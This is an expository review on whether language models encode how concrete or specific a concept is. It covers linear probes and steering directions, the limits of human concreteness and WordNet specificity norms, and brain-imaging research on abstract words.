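# Do Language Models Represent How Abstract a Concept Is?

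## What would it mean for a language model to represent abstraction level?

A concept's "abstraction level" can mean more than one thing. *Justice* is abstract because it is intangible, whereas anyone can see, peel and taste a *banana*. *Furniture* is abstract because it is general. Every piece of furniture is a solid object, but the word covers tables, couches and rocking chairs, so it gives little idea of what any one piece looks like. *Impressionism*, an artistic movement, is intangible but narrower than art in general.

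Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) distinguish concreteness from specificity in *On abstraction*. Concreteness is the degree to which people can experience a word's referent through the senses or action, and its opposite is abstractness. Specificity is how narrow a category is, and its opposite is generality. A concept is concrete or abstract in itself, but it is specific or general only relative to other concepts. For example, *table* is more specific than *furniture* but more general than *kitchen table*. According to *ABOUT Abstraction*, a page from the ABSTRACTION project's research group in Bologna, psychologists tend to study concreteness while linguists and computer scientists often study specificity, which can lead them to misunderstand one another.

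The third property, content independence, applies more to arguments and relations than to single words. A representation is content-independent if it encodes the form of an argument or relation without its subject matter. For example, "All A are B" and "All B are C" imply that all A are C, whether the letters stand for bananas or theories. "Abstraction level" covers all three properties, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

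Psychologists have distinguished several senses of "abstract". *Abstraction in perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 2003) reviewed six, and *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction* (Reed, 2016) proposed three: an abstract idea may lack a material referent, keep only some attributes of a thing, or apply to many instances of a category. The second of Reed's senses is the closest to content independence.

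Researchers look for these properties inside language models partly for practical reasons. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that researchers have proposed reading a model's internal numbers to detect and even control its behaviour. If abstraction level could be read from these numbers, developers might use it to monitor a model, or adjust it so that the model reasons from the form of an argument and is less swayed by the topic.

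### Tokens, hidden states and directions

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A series of processing stages, called layers, then revises each list, drawing on the tokens that came earlier in the text. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studies five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In each of these models, a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers.

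The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the last token has access to all the tokens before it, while earlier tokens have access to only some of them. In "a small window of opportunity", a phrase that Ghosh and Jiang (2026) discuss in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, the hidden state of "window" cannot reflect the later word "opportunity", so it cannot fully reflect that "window" is figurative here. Researchers therefore often read the hidden state of a later token.

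A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. To find where a hidden state *h* lies along a direction *w*, one multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the products:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Concreteness would vary along a direction in the model's hidden states if *banana* and *hammer* scored high on it, *justice* and *hope* scored low, and less clear-cut words fell in between. Each hidden state has a coordinate on many such directions, so a single state can carry concreteness along with grammatical number, sentiment and many other properties. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this picture at length.

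Some properties need a subspace, which is a small set of directions taken together. Days of the week are the standard example. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, so the days naturally form a circle, which does not fit on a line. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite days and months as properties for which the model uses a two-dimensional structure in its computation and a single direction is not enough.

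### The linear representation hypothesis

The expectation that models store properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues (2022) made it popular with the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, connect its prominence to word vectors from 2013, in which *king* minus *queen* was close to *man* minus *woman*. They also separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Models' circular representation of the days of the week is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows exceptions, so a defender can treat any counterexample as one of them.

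Their remedy is to state each claim about one feature, in one model, at one location, on one dataset. The choice of feature can matter a great deal. Nanda and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, trained linear probes (weighted sums fitted to predict a property) on a model that had learned from records of Othello games. The probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Someone who looks for "abstractness" in general could likewise miss that a model represents concreteness and specificity separately.

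The hypothesis is about properties of the input, whereas people who work on neural networks often say that later layers are "more abstract", which describes the processing. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, use "abstraction" in this second sense, for the ability to represent features that the surface of the language does not supply. Even in this sense, layers become more abstract only towards the middle of the network, and the later half gradually adapts these features to predicting the next token. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found across ten models that the final layer is rarely the best one for reading psychological properties of words.

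This leaves open whether a model represents how abstract a concept is. In a middle layer, the hidden states for *banana* and *justice* are both abstract in the sense that they have moved away from spelling and surface form. The question is whether the two states at that layer also differ in a way that marks *banana* as concrete and *justice* as abstract.

### Four claims of increasing strength

"The model represents abstraction level" can stand for any of the following claims:

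1. A probe can decode the property from the model's hidden states.
2. The property lies along one direction, or within a subspace of a few.
3. The model uses that direction when it produces its output.
4. The direction means the same thing across contexts, languages and models.

Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller navigates using only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.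 *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) discusses Harding's further condition that the state must be able to misrepresent. A hidden state that wrongly marked justice as something one can pick up would meet this condition.

Decoding is the least demanding of the four claims. It is supported if a probe trained on some words can predict, from hidden states, how abstract people judge other words to be. The claim is weaker if the probe succeeds only on its training words, or if a word's length or frequency would predict the judgements equally well. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports this problem for a much simpler property, how deeply a bracket is nested. The probes were right at least 99% of the time on training tokens but only 53–57% of the time on new ones. Accuracy on new tokens was still far above chance (9%), but it probably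 dropped because the probes had learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth.

A probe that passes this test may still be detecting a related property instead of the intended one. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a structure that, judging by the model's errors, seems to mark sentences that resist an ordinary reading rather than impossibility specifically. Similarly, a probe that separates *banana* from *justice* might be responding to emotional charge, which Bolognesi and colleagues observe is common in general, intangible concepts.

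A linear probe can also succeed when a property is spread over several directions, because the single direction given by the probe's weights may be a compromise between them. Bassi and Tomar tested for this by averaging the hidden states for each value of a property and counting how many axes it took to capture 90% of the variation among the averages. In all three models they studied, one axis was enough for bracket depth and for the column of a table. Python indentation took two or three. The order of magnitude of a number took four or five, and the values did not line up in order, although a linear probe could still predict them fairly well. For concreteness, the evidence for a single direction would be words arranged along one axis roughly as people rate them, which is close to what Ghosh and Jiang claim to have found. Scrambled order, or a need for many axes, would be evidence against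 a single direction.

The four opening words can help identify what such an axis tracks. If it tracks concreteness, *banana* and *furniture* should fall towards one end and *justice* and *Impressionism* towards the other. If it tracks specificity, *banana* should fall near *Impressionism*, and *furniture* near *justice*. If *banana* stood apart and the other three clustered together, the axis would be a blend of the two properties, and calling it an "abstraction direction" would hide that.

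A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses a direction, because that is a causal question. Researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Pushing the states towards the abstract end should make the text more abstract in the relevant sense, and removing the direction should worsen performance on tasks that depend on the property. Both effects have to be larger than those of an equal change along a random direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a negative result for networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Probes could decode many task variables from the networks' internal states, but removing the directions the probes found had little effect, or about the same effect as removing random ones.

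What an intervention shows also depends on which output the researchers measure. When Bassi and Tomar overwrote the subspaces they had identified, probe accuracy fell sharply. This shows that those subspaces contain the information but, as they point out, not that the model's own predictions depend on them.

A failed removal is not conclusive either, because the experimenter may have removed the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that read the concept best and those that changed the output best fell in different parts of the range. According to Yao and colleagues, the two need not agree because a probe is a rule for measuring hidden states and a push is a displacement of them, which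 are different mathematical objects even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer states that changed the model's answer when the researchers swapped them, although probes recovered little about the count from them. So the four claims do not form a strict hierarchy, and a weak result on decoding does not rule out use.

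It is harder to judge whether a direction keeps the same meaning across contexts, because a word's score should sometimes change. *Window* should score as concrete in a sentence about broken glass and as abstract in one about opportunity. Scores should not change when the property itself hasn't, but Lampinen and colleagues found that they did for factuality. In Google's Gemma 3, they fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, then placed before the questions a short exchange establishing that it was "opposite day". Within a few turns, the incorrect answers scored as the factual ones. They refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included, but it still reversed during role-play conversations about the model's consciousness and about chakras. This happened only for questions on the topic of the conversation, while answers to general questions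 stayed roughly in place. A concreteness direction would fail in the same way if it scored *banana* as abstract halfway through a discussion of metaphysics.

To test whether a direction represents abstraction level across languages, researchers can fit it on English words and see whether it also orders their translations correctly from concrete to abstract. This is worth testing because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can change between languages and between layers of one model.

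Comparing models takes an extra step because their hidden states can differ in length and their axes don't correspond. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted a linear map between each pair of models on neutral text and used it to transfer the directions. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering directions, which are used to change the output, kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set beforehand. A concreteness probe that transfers between two models is good evidence that both represent the information in a similar form, but it doesn't show whether steering along the matching direction would affect both in the same way.

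## What do human ratings of concreteness and specificity measure?

Researchers need human ratings of words to train or test a probe for concreteness. For English, they usually use one large set of norms, which is what psychologists call average ratings of many words. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) provides these averages for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions such as "zebra crossing". A probe trained on these averages learns to predict whatever they measure, and it learns their flaws too.

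### The Brysbaert norms

The raters were 4,237 people in the United States who used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received 75 cents for each list of about 300 words. They rated every word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or marked it N if they did not know it. Most words got at least 25 ratings, and the researchers kept only words that at least 85% of raters knew.

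According to the instructions, a concrete word refers to something people can experience through their senses or actions, and the easiest way to explain it is to point or demonstrate. For example, one can explain "couch" by pointing to a couch, "jump" by jumping, and "sweet" by giving someone sugar. The meaning of an abstract word, such as "justice", depends on language, so one has to explain it with other words. The average concreteness ratings are 5.0 for "carrot", 4.85 for "dog", 1.71 for "religion", 1.41 for "equality" and 1.19 for "hope".

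The instructions asked raters to consider all the senses, but the average ratings mostly reflect sight and touch. Brysbaert and colleagues compared the concreteness ratings with other ratings of how strongly people experience a word's referent through each sense. Concreteness correlated at 0.45 with vision and 0.41 with touch, but only 0.19 with smell, 0.02 with taste and −0.26 with hearing. "Deafening" and "noisy" score just 1.41 and 1.69 for concreteness, although they are at or near the top of the five-point scale for hearing. "Loving" scores 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, though far more people have loved than have sailed. A direction fitted to these ratings is therefore closer to "can be seen and touched" than to "can be experienced". *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (2020) provides ratings of 39,707 concepts on eleven separate dimensions, six for perception and five for action with different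 parts of the body.

The ratings also differ by part of speech. Ghosh and Jiang found that the norms average 3.52 for nouns, 2.92 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives. Noun ratings are also the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.01, compared with 0.76 for verbs and 0.51 for adjectives. In *The linguistic dimensions of concrete and abstract concepts*, Strik Lievers, Bolognesi and Winter (2021) calculated that part of speech alone accounts for 26% of the variation in the ratings. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.51, so a probe that detected only part of speech could look moderately successful on a list that mixes nouns, verbs and adjectives.

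Restricting the list to nouns, as Ghosh and Jiang did, removes this shortcut but leaves others. Strik Lievers and colleagues found that, excluding compounds, each additional meaningful part of a word (such as "un-" or "-ness") was associated with a drop of about half a point in concreteness. Concreteness also varies with the particular ending, as words in "-ness" and "-ity" tend to be abstract, while words in "-er", such as "worker", average 3.91. A probe could use these endings to predict concreteness without using any information about what the words mean.

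### How closely could a perfect probe match the ratings?

An average of 25 ratings contains some noise, which limits how well even a perfect probe could predict it. Researchers usually measure this noise by splitting the raters into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. Brysbaert and colleagues instead compared their norms with those in the older MRC database and found a correlation of 0.919 across 3,935 shared words. Their screening may have raised this figure slightly, because they had discarded raters whose answers on control words agreed poorly with the MRC ratings.

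If the two collections measure the same property with equal noise, about 92% of the variation in each reflects that property and the rest is noise. A perfect measure of concreteness could then correlate with either collection at no more than the square root of 0.92, or about 0.96.

The spread of individual ratings gives a second estimate of the limit. Suppose the ratings of a typical noun have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 such ratings has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2 points, and a noise variance of 0.04. The total variance of the noun averages is 1.01², or about 1.02, so about 96% of it reflects real differences between nouns, and the limit is about √0.96, or 0.98. This is higher than the first estimate, partly because real differences between the two collections also count as noise in the first.

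Ghosh and Jiang's probes reached 0.98 when the model's input was a noun without a sentence. That is so close to the maximum that it is worth checking whether any of the test nouns were also in the training data.

### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

The noise is much worse for some words than for others. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, points out that a word can average 3 because all the raters chose 3, which gives a standard deviation of 0, or because half chose 1 and half chose 5, which gives a standard deviation of 2 even though no rater chose 3.

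Pollock plotted the average and standard deviation of the concreteness ratings for 14,592 nouns from the Brysbaert norms. Raters mostly agreed on words near the ends of the scale, more so at the concrete end. They almost never agreed on words in the middle, where only a handful with an average near 3 had a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Raters disagreed sharply about mid-scale words such as "audit", "minute", "abyss" and "spectrum". They came closer to agreeing that "diesel", "leader", "viewpoint" and "stampede" are in between, but words in this group still have standard deviations a little above 1.

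This weakens the case for treating concreteness as a continuous scale. Brysbaert and colleagues observe that the average ratings peak near each end of the scale, and they mention the possibility that abstract and concrete words are two kinds rather than two ends of a continuum. A probe could match such ratings fairly well by sorting words into two bins. To show that a model represents degrees of concreteness, researchers would need words that people agree are intermediate, and the norms contain few.

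Choosing only words with extreme average ratings partly solves the problem. Ghosh and Jiang, for example, contrast nouns rated 4 or higher with nouns rated 2 or lower. But a word can average 2 with a standard deviation above 1, so some raters must have placed it in the concrete half. Pollock found this problem in 11 of 12 psychology experiments, where the average standard deviation was above 1 for the "abstract" words and below 1 for the "concrete" words, so the experiments compared words that people agree are concrete with words that people disagree about.

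Pollock then tested whether the best-known finding in the field, that people remember concrete words better, holds when the words are chosen more carefully. In the first experiment, participants recalled 58% of the concrete words and 56% of the abstract ones, not a significant difference. A second experiment found no advantage either, although participants remembered so few words that it could have missed one. In both experiments, the abstract words were more emotionally charged than the concrete ones, and emotional words are easier to process. When Pollock balanced emotional charge in a third experiment, the effect of concreteness appeared. So the ratings capture something that matters to memory, at least at the ends of the scale, but a comparison that doesn't account for emotion can miss the effect.

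One remedy is to drop the words that raters disagree about. Strik Lievers and colleagues kept them but gave them less weight, and the share of variation explained by part of speech rose from 26% to 34%. The disputed words had been obscuring a real relationship, and they could also obscure the relationship between hidden states and concreteness.

### One score for several meanings

Raters disagree partly because they have different meanings of a word in mind. Pollock's example is "deed", which can mean an act or a document that proves ownership of a house. The raters saw each word on its own, so they couldn't tell which meaning was intended. Löhr (2021), whose argument Strik Lievers and colleagues take up, objects that such studies collect ratings of words, not concepts, and that one word could have a different concreteness score for each of its senses.

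Brysbaert and colleagues attribute the largest differences between their concreteness norms and the older MRC database mainly to ambiguous words. "Can" scores 4.55 in the newer norms, presumably because raters thought of a tin, but falls below the middle of the MRC scale. "Patient" is fairly concrete in the MRC database but scores only 2.50 in the newer norms, perhaps because fewer raters thought of someone in a hospital.

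Ambiguity also complicates comparisons between languages. English "air" scores 4.11, whereas French "air" scores 1.93 in a separate French study. Strik Lievers and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the two words differ in meaning and that the raters received different instructions. If a direction fitted on English words misplaces a French translation, the error may come from the model or from the labels.

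Figurative language makes the problem systematic, because metaphors often give a concrete word an abstract sense. "Support" can mean a wooden beam or the help of a friend, and "field" a meadow or an area of research. In *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings* (2019), Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues collected ratings of 96 English nouns from 230 people to compare metaphorical with literal meanings. According to Bolognesi's summary in *Beyond concreteness* (2025), people rated the nouns much more consistently once a sentence made the meaning clear. They reliably judged the literal uses to be concrete and the metaphorical uses abstract.

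One way to account for context is to have people rate words in sentences, as Montefinese and colleagues (2023) did for English and Italian in a dataset called CONcreTEXT. Bolognesi notes that the dataset is small, so it is only a partial remedy. Ghosh and Jiang cite its finding that ratings in context generally correlate highly with ratings of the same words in isolation. This supports using isolated ratings for ordinary text, where a word usually has the meaning that raters would think of first, more than for figurative text, where those ratings are most likely to be wrong.

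Ghosh and Jiang therefore made their own dataset. They had GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, write one literal and one figurative sentence for each of 600 nouns with ratings above 4.5. In one pair, a storm damages a roof and a company puts a roof on salaries. Two people checked the sentences and accepted all 600 literal ones and 572 figurative ones. Since both sentences in a pair use the same noun, its spelling and frequency cannot explain a difference between them. But the sentences are labeled only as literal or figurative, so the labels cannot show whether a model places a mildly figurative use between the two.

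### Measuring specificity with WordNet

There were no comparable ratings of specificity until recently, so researchers have often calculated it from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. *Entity* is at the top, and *table* comes under *furniture*. The further down a noun is, the more specific its category should be.

Bolognesi and colleagues turned this into a score:

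specificity = (1 + d) / 20

Here *d* is the number of more general terms above the word, direct and indirect, and 20 is the maximum depth of the hierarchy. A noun with 5 terms above it scores (1 + 5)/20 = 0.30, and each additional term adds 0.05. The researchers also tried two more complicated formulas that use the number of narrower terms below the word. The scores from all three formulas had correlations of at least 0.82.

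They then compared specificity with the Brysbaert concreteness ratings for 13,518 nouns. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.36, depending on the formula and the type of correlation. It would be close to 1 if the two properties were nearly the same. Even at 0.36, they share only about 13% of their variation. Concrete nouns tend to be more specific, but it is hard to predict how specific a noun is from its concreteness alone.

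To see what kinds of words result when the two properties come apart, Bolognesi and colleagues rescaled specificity to run from 1 to 5 and looked at the four possible combinations. These are some of the nouns they found:

| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | absurdity, belief, desire, idea | seafood, cloth, fabric, forest |
| **Specific** | fundamentalism, monotheism, summons, bootleg | aspirin, heifer, bread, scissors |

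The general abstract words and the specific concrete words are the textbook examples of "abstract" and "concrete". Many of the general concrete nouns refer to materials or collections without a definite shape. The specific abstract nouns often name things that exist only because societies created them, such as a religious doctrine or an order to appear in court.

The four groups differ greatly in size, with 2,627 nouns scoring below 2.5 on both scales but only ten scoring above 3 for specificity and below 3 for concreteness. This is partly a consequence of the specificity scale, on which the average score was 2.19 and few nouns of any kind scored above 3. Still, a random sample of nouns will contain many like *idea* and hardly any like *monotheism*, so a probe trained on it will have few examples from which to learn that abstract words can be specific.

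### Problems with WordNet, and ratings by people

WordNet is a rough guide to specificity. For a word with several senses, Bolognesi and colleagues used the first one WordNet lists, which is not always the one people think of. The first sense of "tablespoon" is the amount a tablespoon holds, so WordNet puts the word under *abstraction* rather than among physical objects. Even a single sense of a word can belong to incompatible branches. A "letter" is both a document, which is physical, and a text, which WordNet classes as an abstraction.

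Errors like these probably make the correlation with concreteness look weaker than it is. The people who rated "tablespoon" were presumably picturing a spoon, but its specificity score is for the quantity. Bolognesi and colleagues report that the correlation rose within both the abstract and the physical branches when they excluded words with more than one parent in the hierarchy. The 0.36 correlation is therefore best read as an estimate for this measure of specificity.

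Depth in the hierarchy also reflects what specialists know. *Word Ladders* (Bolognesi, Collacciani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain from "insect" through "beetle", "lamellicorn beetle", "scarabaeid" and "dung beetle" to "Scarabaeus sacer". By the formula above, "Scarabaeus sacer" scores 0.25 higher than "insect", a quarter of the scale, although few speakers could name the steps between them. Concepts in areas that biologists have classified in detail will look more specific than concepts in areas that nobody has classified as finely, whatever ordinary speakers think.

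For this reason, researchers in Bologna have begun collecting specificity ratings from people, first for Italian (Bolognesi and Caselli, 2023) and then for English (Ravelli and colleagues, 2024). Specificity is relative, so it is hard to rate a word by itself. The researchers instead showed people four words at a time and asked them to pick the most specific and the most general. Given "reluctant", "surprised", "shy" and "emotional", for example, a participant should pick "reluctant" as the most specific and "emotional" as the most general. The researchers then combined many such choices to place each word on a scale. The method is slow, and both datasets are small.

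*Word Ladders* describes a faster alternative, a mobile game in which players start from a word such as "apple" and add more general words above it ("fruit", "food") and more specific ones below ("Granny Smith"). A word's specificity is its position in the ladder divided by the ladder's length. The game can gather far more data than a laboratory study, and it shows which categories people use. The data will need cleaning because players also enter words related in other ways, such as a part and its whole.

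The Bologna group has also used language models to estimate specificity. Bolognesi reports that the estimates approximate human ratings but that the models perform inconsistently across tasks. Using such estimates as labels in a study of what models represent carries the further risk that a probe succeeds because the model that produced the labels makes the same mistakes as the model under study.

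### Was specificity overlooked?

In *Beyond concreteness*, Bolognesi argues that psychologists have neglected specificity and that this neglect may explain why research on concreteness has produced mixed results. If the concrete words in an experiment are also more specific than the abstract ones, either property could explain a difference in results between the two groups.

In an Italian experiment by Lamarra and colleagues (2025), people decided whether words referred to something concrete or abstract. They responded faster to specific words than to general ones, whether the words were concrete or abstract. Concreteness also had an effect, independent of specificity. Neither effect appeared when people only had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This suggests that both properties matter more when people think about a word's meaning than when they merely recognise it.

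Rambelli and Bolognesi examined large collections of English and Italian text and found that a word's specificity predicted the variety of contexts it occurs in better than its concreteness did. Psychologists had proposed that abstract words occur in a wider variety of contexts than concrete words, but general nouns occurred in more contexts than specific nouns regardless of how concrete they were. Language models learn from the contexts in which words occur, so they may well pick up on this difference between general and specific nouns. A probe for concreteness may therefore be measuring specificity if it relies on how varied a word's contexts are.

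Most of this evidence comes from Bolognesi's own research group, and some of the group's studies are unpublished. But the case for measuring specificity does not depend on every result being correct, because even a modest correlation between concreteness and specificity makes a study that measures only one of them ambiguous.

### What labels would separate the two properties?

Researchers first need concreteness and specificity scores for every word, with both scores referring to the same sense of the word. Combining the Brysbaert norms with WordNet does not guarantee that the senses match, as "tablespoon" shows. Researchers need both scores because, in a sample like the 13,518 nouns, the output of a probe that perfectly measured only concreteness would still correlate with specificity at around 0.3.

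The words should also cover all four combinations in roughly equal numbers. Specific abstract nouns are rare in a random sample, so researchers have to search for them. Bolognesi points to religion as a good source because it can be divided into ever narrower categories, from monotheism to Christianity to Protestantism to Calvinism. Phrases help too, since "restorative justice" is more specific than "justice" but no more concrete. Among concrete terms, "black oak" is more specific than "tree", though both name things one can see and touch.

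Sentences rated separately for each property are also necessary. The closest existing dataset comes from *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (Collacciani, Ravelli and Bolognesi, 2024). It contains 324 sentences built around 60 nouns, with four to eight sentences per noun. One group of 240 people rated how abstract the noun's referent was in each sentence. Another 240 rated its inclusiveness, meaning how much of the category the noun referred to, from one member to all of them. Both scales ran from 0 to 1.

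Context can change a word's ratings greatly even when the word is literal. In a sentence about a cat that shook its head and meowed, "cat" scored 0.06 for abstractness and 0.01 for inclusiveness. In a sentence about how Linnaeus classified the domestic cat, it scored 0.89 and 0.85. The second sentence is about a species, which can't be touched. The abstractness score for "mind", which is already an abstract word, rose less, from 0.64 in a sentence about one person's mind to 0.90 in a sentence about minds in general.

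Inclusiveness is how much of a category a sentence refers to, whereas specificity is how narrow the category is. A sentence about all black oaks is highly inclusive, even though "black oak" is a specific term. A dataset that separates concreteness from specificity would need to use the design of Collacciani and colleagues, but with questions about the category itself.

It would also need many raters. In their study, the reliability of a single person's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.52 for inclusiveness and 0.34 for abstractness. Averaging over 30 people raised reliability to 0.97 and 0.94. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, averaging over ten people would have given a reliability of about 0.84 for abstractness. Publishing the individual ratings along with the averages would let researchers find the words people disagree about and leave them out when testing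 a probe.

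## What does brain research on abstract concepts lead us to expect?

Concreteness ratings record people's opinions about words. Psychologists and neuroscientists have also studied how people process those words by measuring response times, memory and brain activity. If the brain treats concreteness as one graded property, it would be natural to look for a single direction that represents it in a language model. If the brain handles abstract words in several ways, the ratings may merge properties that a model represents separately.

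### The concreteness effect and its reversal

In most experiments, people recognise concrete words faster and remember them better than abstract ones. Psychologists call this the concreteness effect. They often measure recognition by how fast people can tell real words from made-up ones.

Concrete words often have other advantages too, such as familiarity. *The representation of abstract words* (Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues, 2011) therefore compared 40 concrete and 40 abstract words matched on 12 other properties. These included length, familiarity, imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind) and context availability (how easily people can think of a situation where the word might appear). The usual advantage reversed, with participants taking 568 milliseconds on average to recognise the abstract words and 590 to recognise the concrete ones.

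The reversal suggests that the usual advantage of concrete words comes from properties that tend to accompany concreteness, and that something else favours abstract words once those properties are equal. Kousta and colleagues think it is emotion, which also hid the memory advantage of concrete words in Pollock's experiments. Words matched this closely are unusual, because imageability alone accounts for more than 72% of the variation in concreteness ratings, so the reversal doesn't mean that people generally recognise *justice* more easily than *banana*.

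Barber, Otten and colleagues (2013), in *Concreteness in word processing*, also found a reversal in response times. But after controlling for imageability and context availability, they still found a difference between concrete and abstract words in electrical recordings from the scalp. The brain can evidently respond to concreteness, or something close to it, even when concrete words are no easier to recognise.

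### Four explanations

According to Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, the mind has a verbal system and an imagery system. The word *dog* engages both, while *justice* engages mainly or only the verbal one. Concrete words should therefore produce extra activity in the brain's visual areas and in both hemispheres. Any advantage concrete words have over abstract ones should disappear when the two are equally easy to picture.

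Context availability theory assumes a single verbal system, in which people understand a word by connecting it to other knowledge. Concrete words have stronger and denser connections. Abstract words should become as easy to understand as concrete ones when a sentence supplies the missing context, and the review *Concrete vs. Abstract Semantics* mentions experiments in which this happened. The theory predicts that the brain will need more effort to process abstract words, but not a separate system.

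Both theories predict no difference in speed when imageability and context availability are equal, so neither explains why people responded faster to the abstract words. Kousta and colleagues propose that all concepts combine language with experience, but that sensory and motor experience matters more for concrete concepts and emotion more for abstract ones. Lenci (2018) calls this the Affective Grounding Hypothesis. It predicts that abstract words will engage brain areas that process emotion. Vigliocco, Kousta and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Representation of Abstract Words*, found such activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, and the activity for abstract words varied with how positive or negative the word was. People also gave abstract words higher ratings for emotion across a set of more than 1,400 English words.

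Emotion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since words like *logic* have little of it. Words for emotions may also not be typical abstract words. In the experiments in *Abstract, emotional and concrete concepts and the activation of mouth-hand effectors*, people recognised emotional words faster than other abstract words and about as fast as concrete ones. *Independence of Valence and Reward in Emotional Word Processing* reports that emotional charge sped up responses to abstract words but slowed responses to concrete ones, so the effects of emotion and abstractness are not additive.

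The fourth account, which Anna Borghi and colleagues call Words as Tools, is about how people learn words. A child can learn *banana* by seeing and eating one, but learns *virtue* mostly from how other people use the word. Abstract concepts should therefore depend more on language and social experience than concrete ones do. One version of the account also links abstract concepts to the mouth, the organ of speech.

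These theories are hard to tell apart with a brain scan. Extra activity in a language area for abstract words would fit both dual coding and Words as Tools, and it would also fit context availability if the activity reflects effort.

### Where brain activity differs

Most of the imaging evidence comes from fMRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The individual studies are small, so researchers pool them. Two meta-analyses from 2021 used activation likelihood estimation, which takes the coordinates of peak activation reported by each study and replaces each point with a three-dimensional bell curve, since the locations are uncertain. The method then combines the curves and looks for places where they overlap more than they would if the points were scattered randomly.

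Bucur and Papagno (2021), in *An ALE meta-analytical review of the neural correlates of abstract and concrete*, pooled 32 studies of single words with 535 participants in total. Concrete words produced more activity in five clusters, mostly towards the back of the brain. These included the left fusiform gyrus, which is important for recognising objects, and the precuneus, which may contribute to visual imagery. Abstract words produced more activity in four clusters, all in the left hemisphere. The largest was mainly in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, best known for its role in speech. The others were in the temporal and parietal lobes. When only nouns were included, the frontal cluster was the only one left for abstract words.

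Del Maschio, Fedeli and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for the Concreteness of Abstract Language*, pooled 33 studies, some of which used sentences, and applied a looser statistical threshold. They also found that mostly posterior areas responded more to concrete words, and that the left inferior frontal and middle temporal gyri responded more to abstract words. But smaller clusters in the left inferior frontal gyrus responded more to concrete words, and the precuneus contained clusters of both kinds. A separate analysis found that concrete and abstract words both engage parts of the left temporal lobe and the left motor cortex.

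The two meta-analyses share 19 studies, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Bucur and Papagno suggest that the frontal activity may reflect the extra control people need to settle on the meaning of an abstract word, and they consider their results most compatible with dual coding. Del Maschio and colleagues instead point out that Broca's area also represents actions of the hand and mouth, and they conclude that abstract concepts draw on more complex bodily experience. The scans cannot settle this disagreement, because they show that a region is active but not which of its functions is responsible.

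Pooling peaks shows where studies agree, but not how large the difference is or whether people need the region to understand the words. The agreement is also only partial. Bucur and Papagno's largest concrete cluster drew on 11 of 22 studies, and their largest abstract cluster drew on 12 of 25.

Studies that find no difference are also easy to miss, because they have no peaks to include. Kousta and colleagues list eight studies that found no region more active for concrete words. Del Maschio and colleagues include four of these when they map regions more active for abstract words, but none when they map regions more active for concrete words. The map for concrete words therefore leaves out some of the evidence against it.

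### Effort, brain damage and electrodes

A brain region can also be more active for concrete words because they are easier to process. *Resolving the Abstract–Concrete Paradox in the Angular Gyrus* (Chiou, Branzi and Jefferies, 2026) examined a parietal region that both meta-analyses associate with concrete words. In scans of 25 people, this region was more active for concrete words than for abstract ones, but people also responded faster to concrete words. When the researchers accounted for response time, the difference in activity disappeared.

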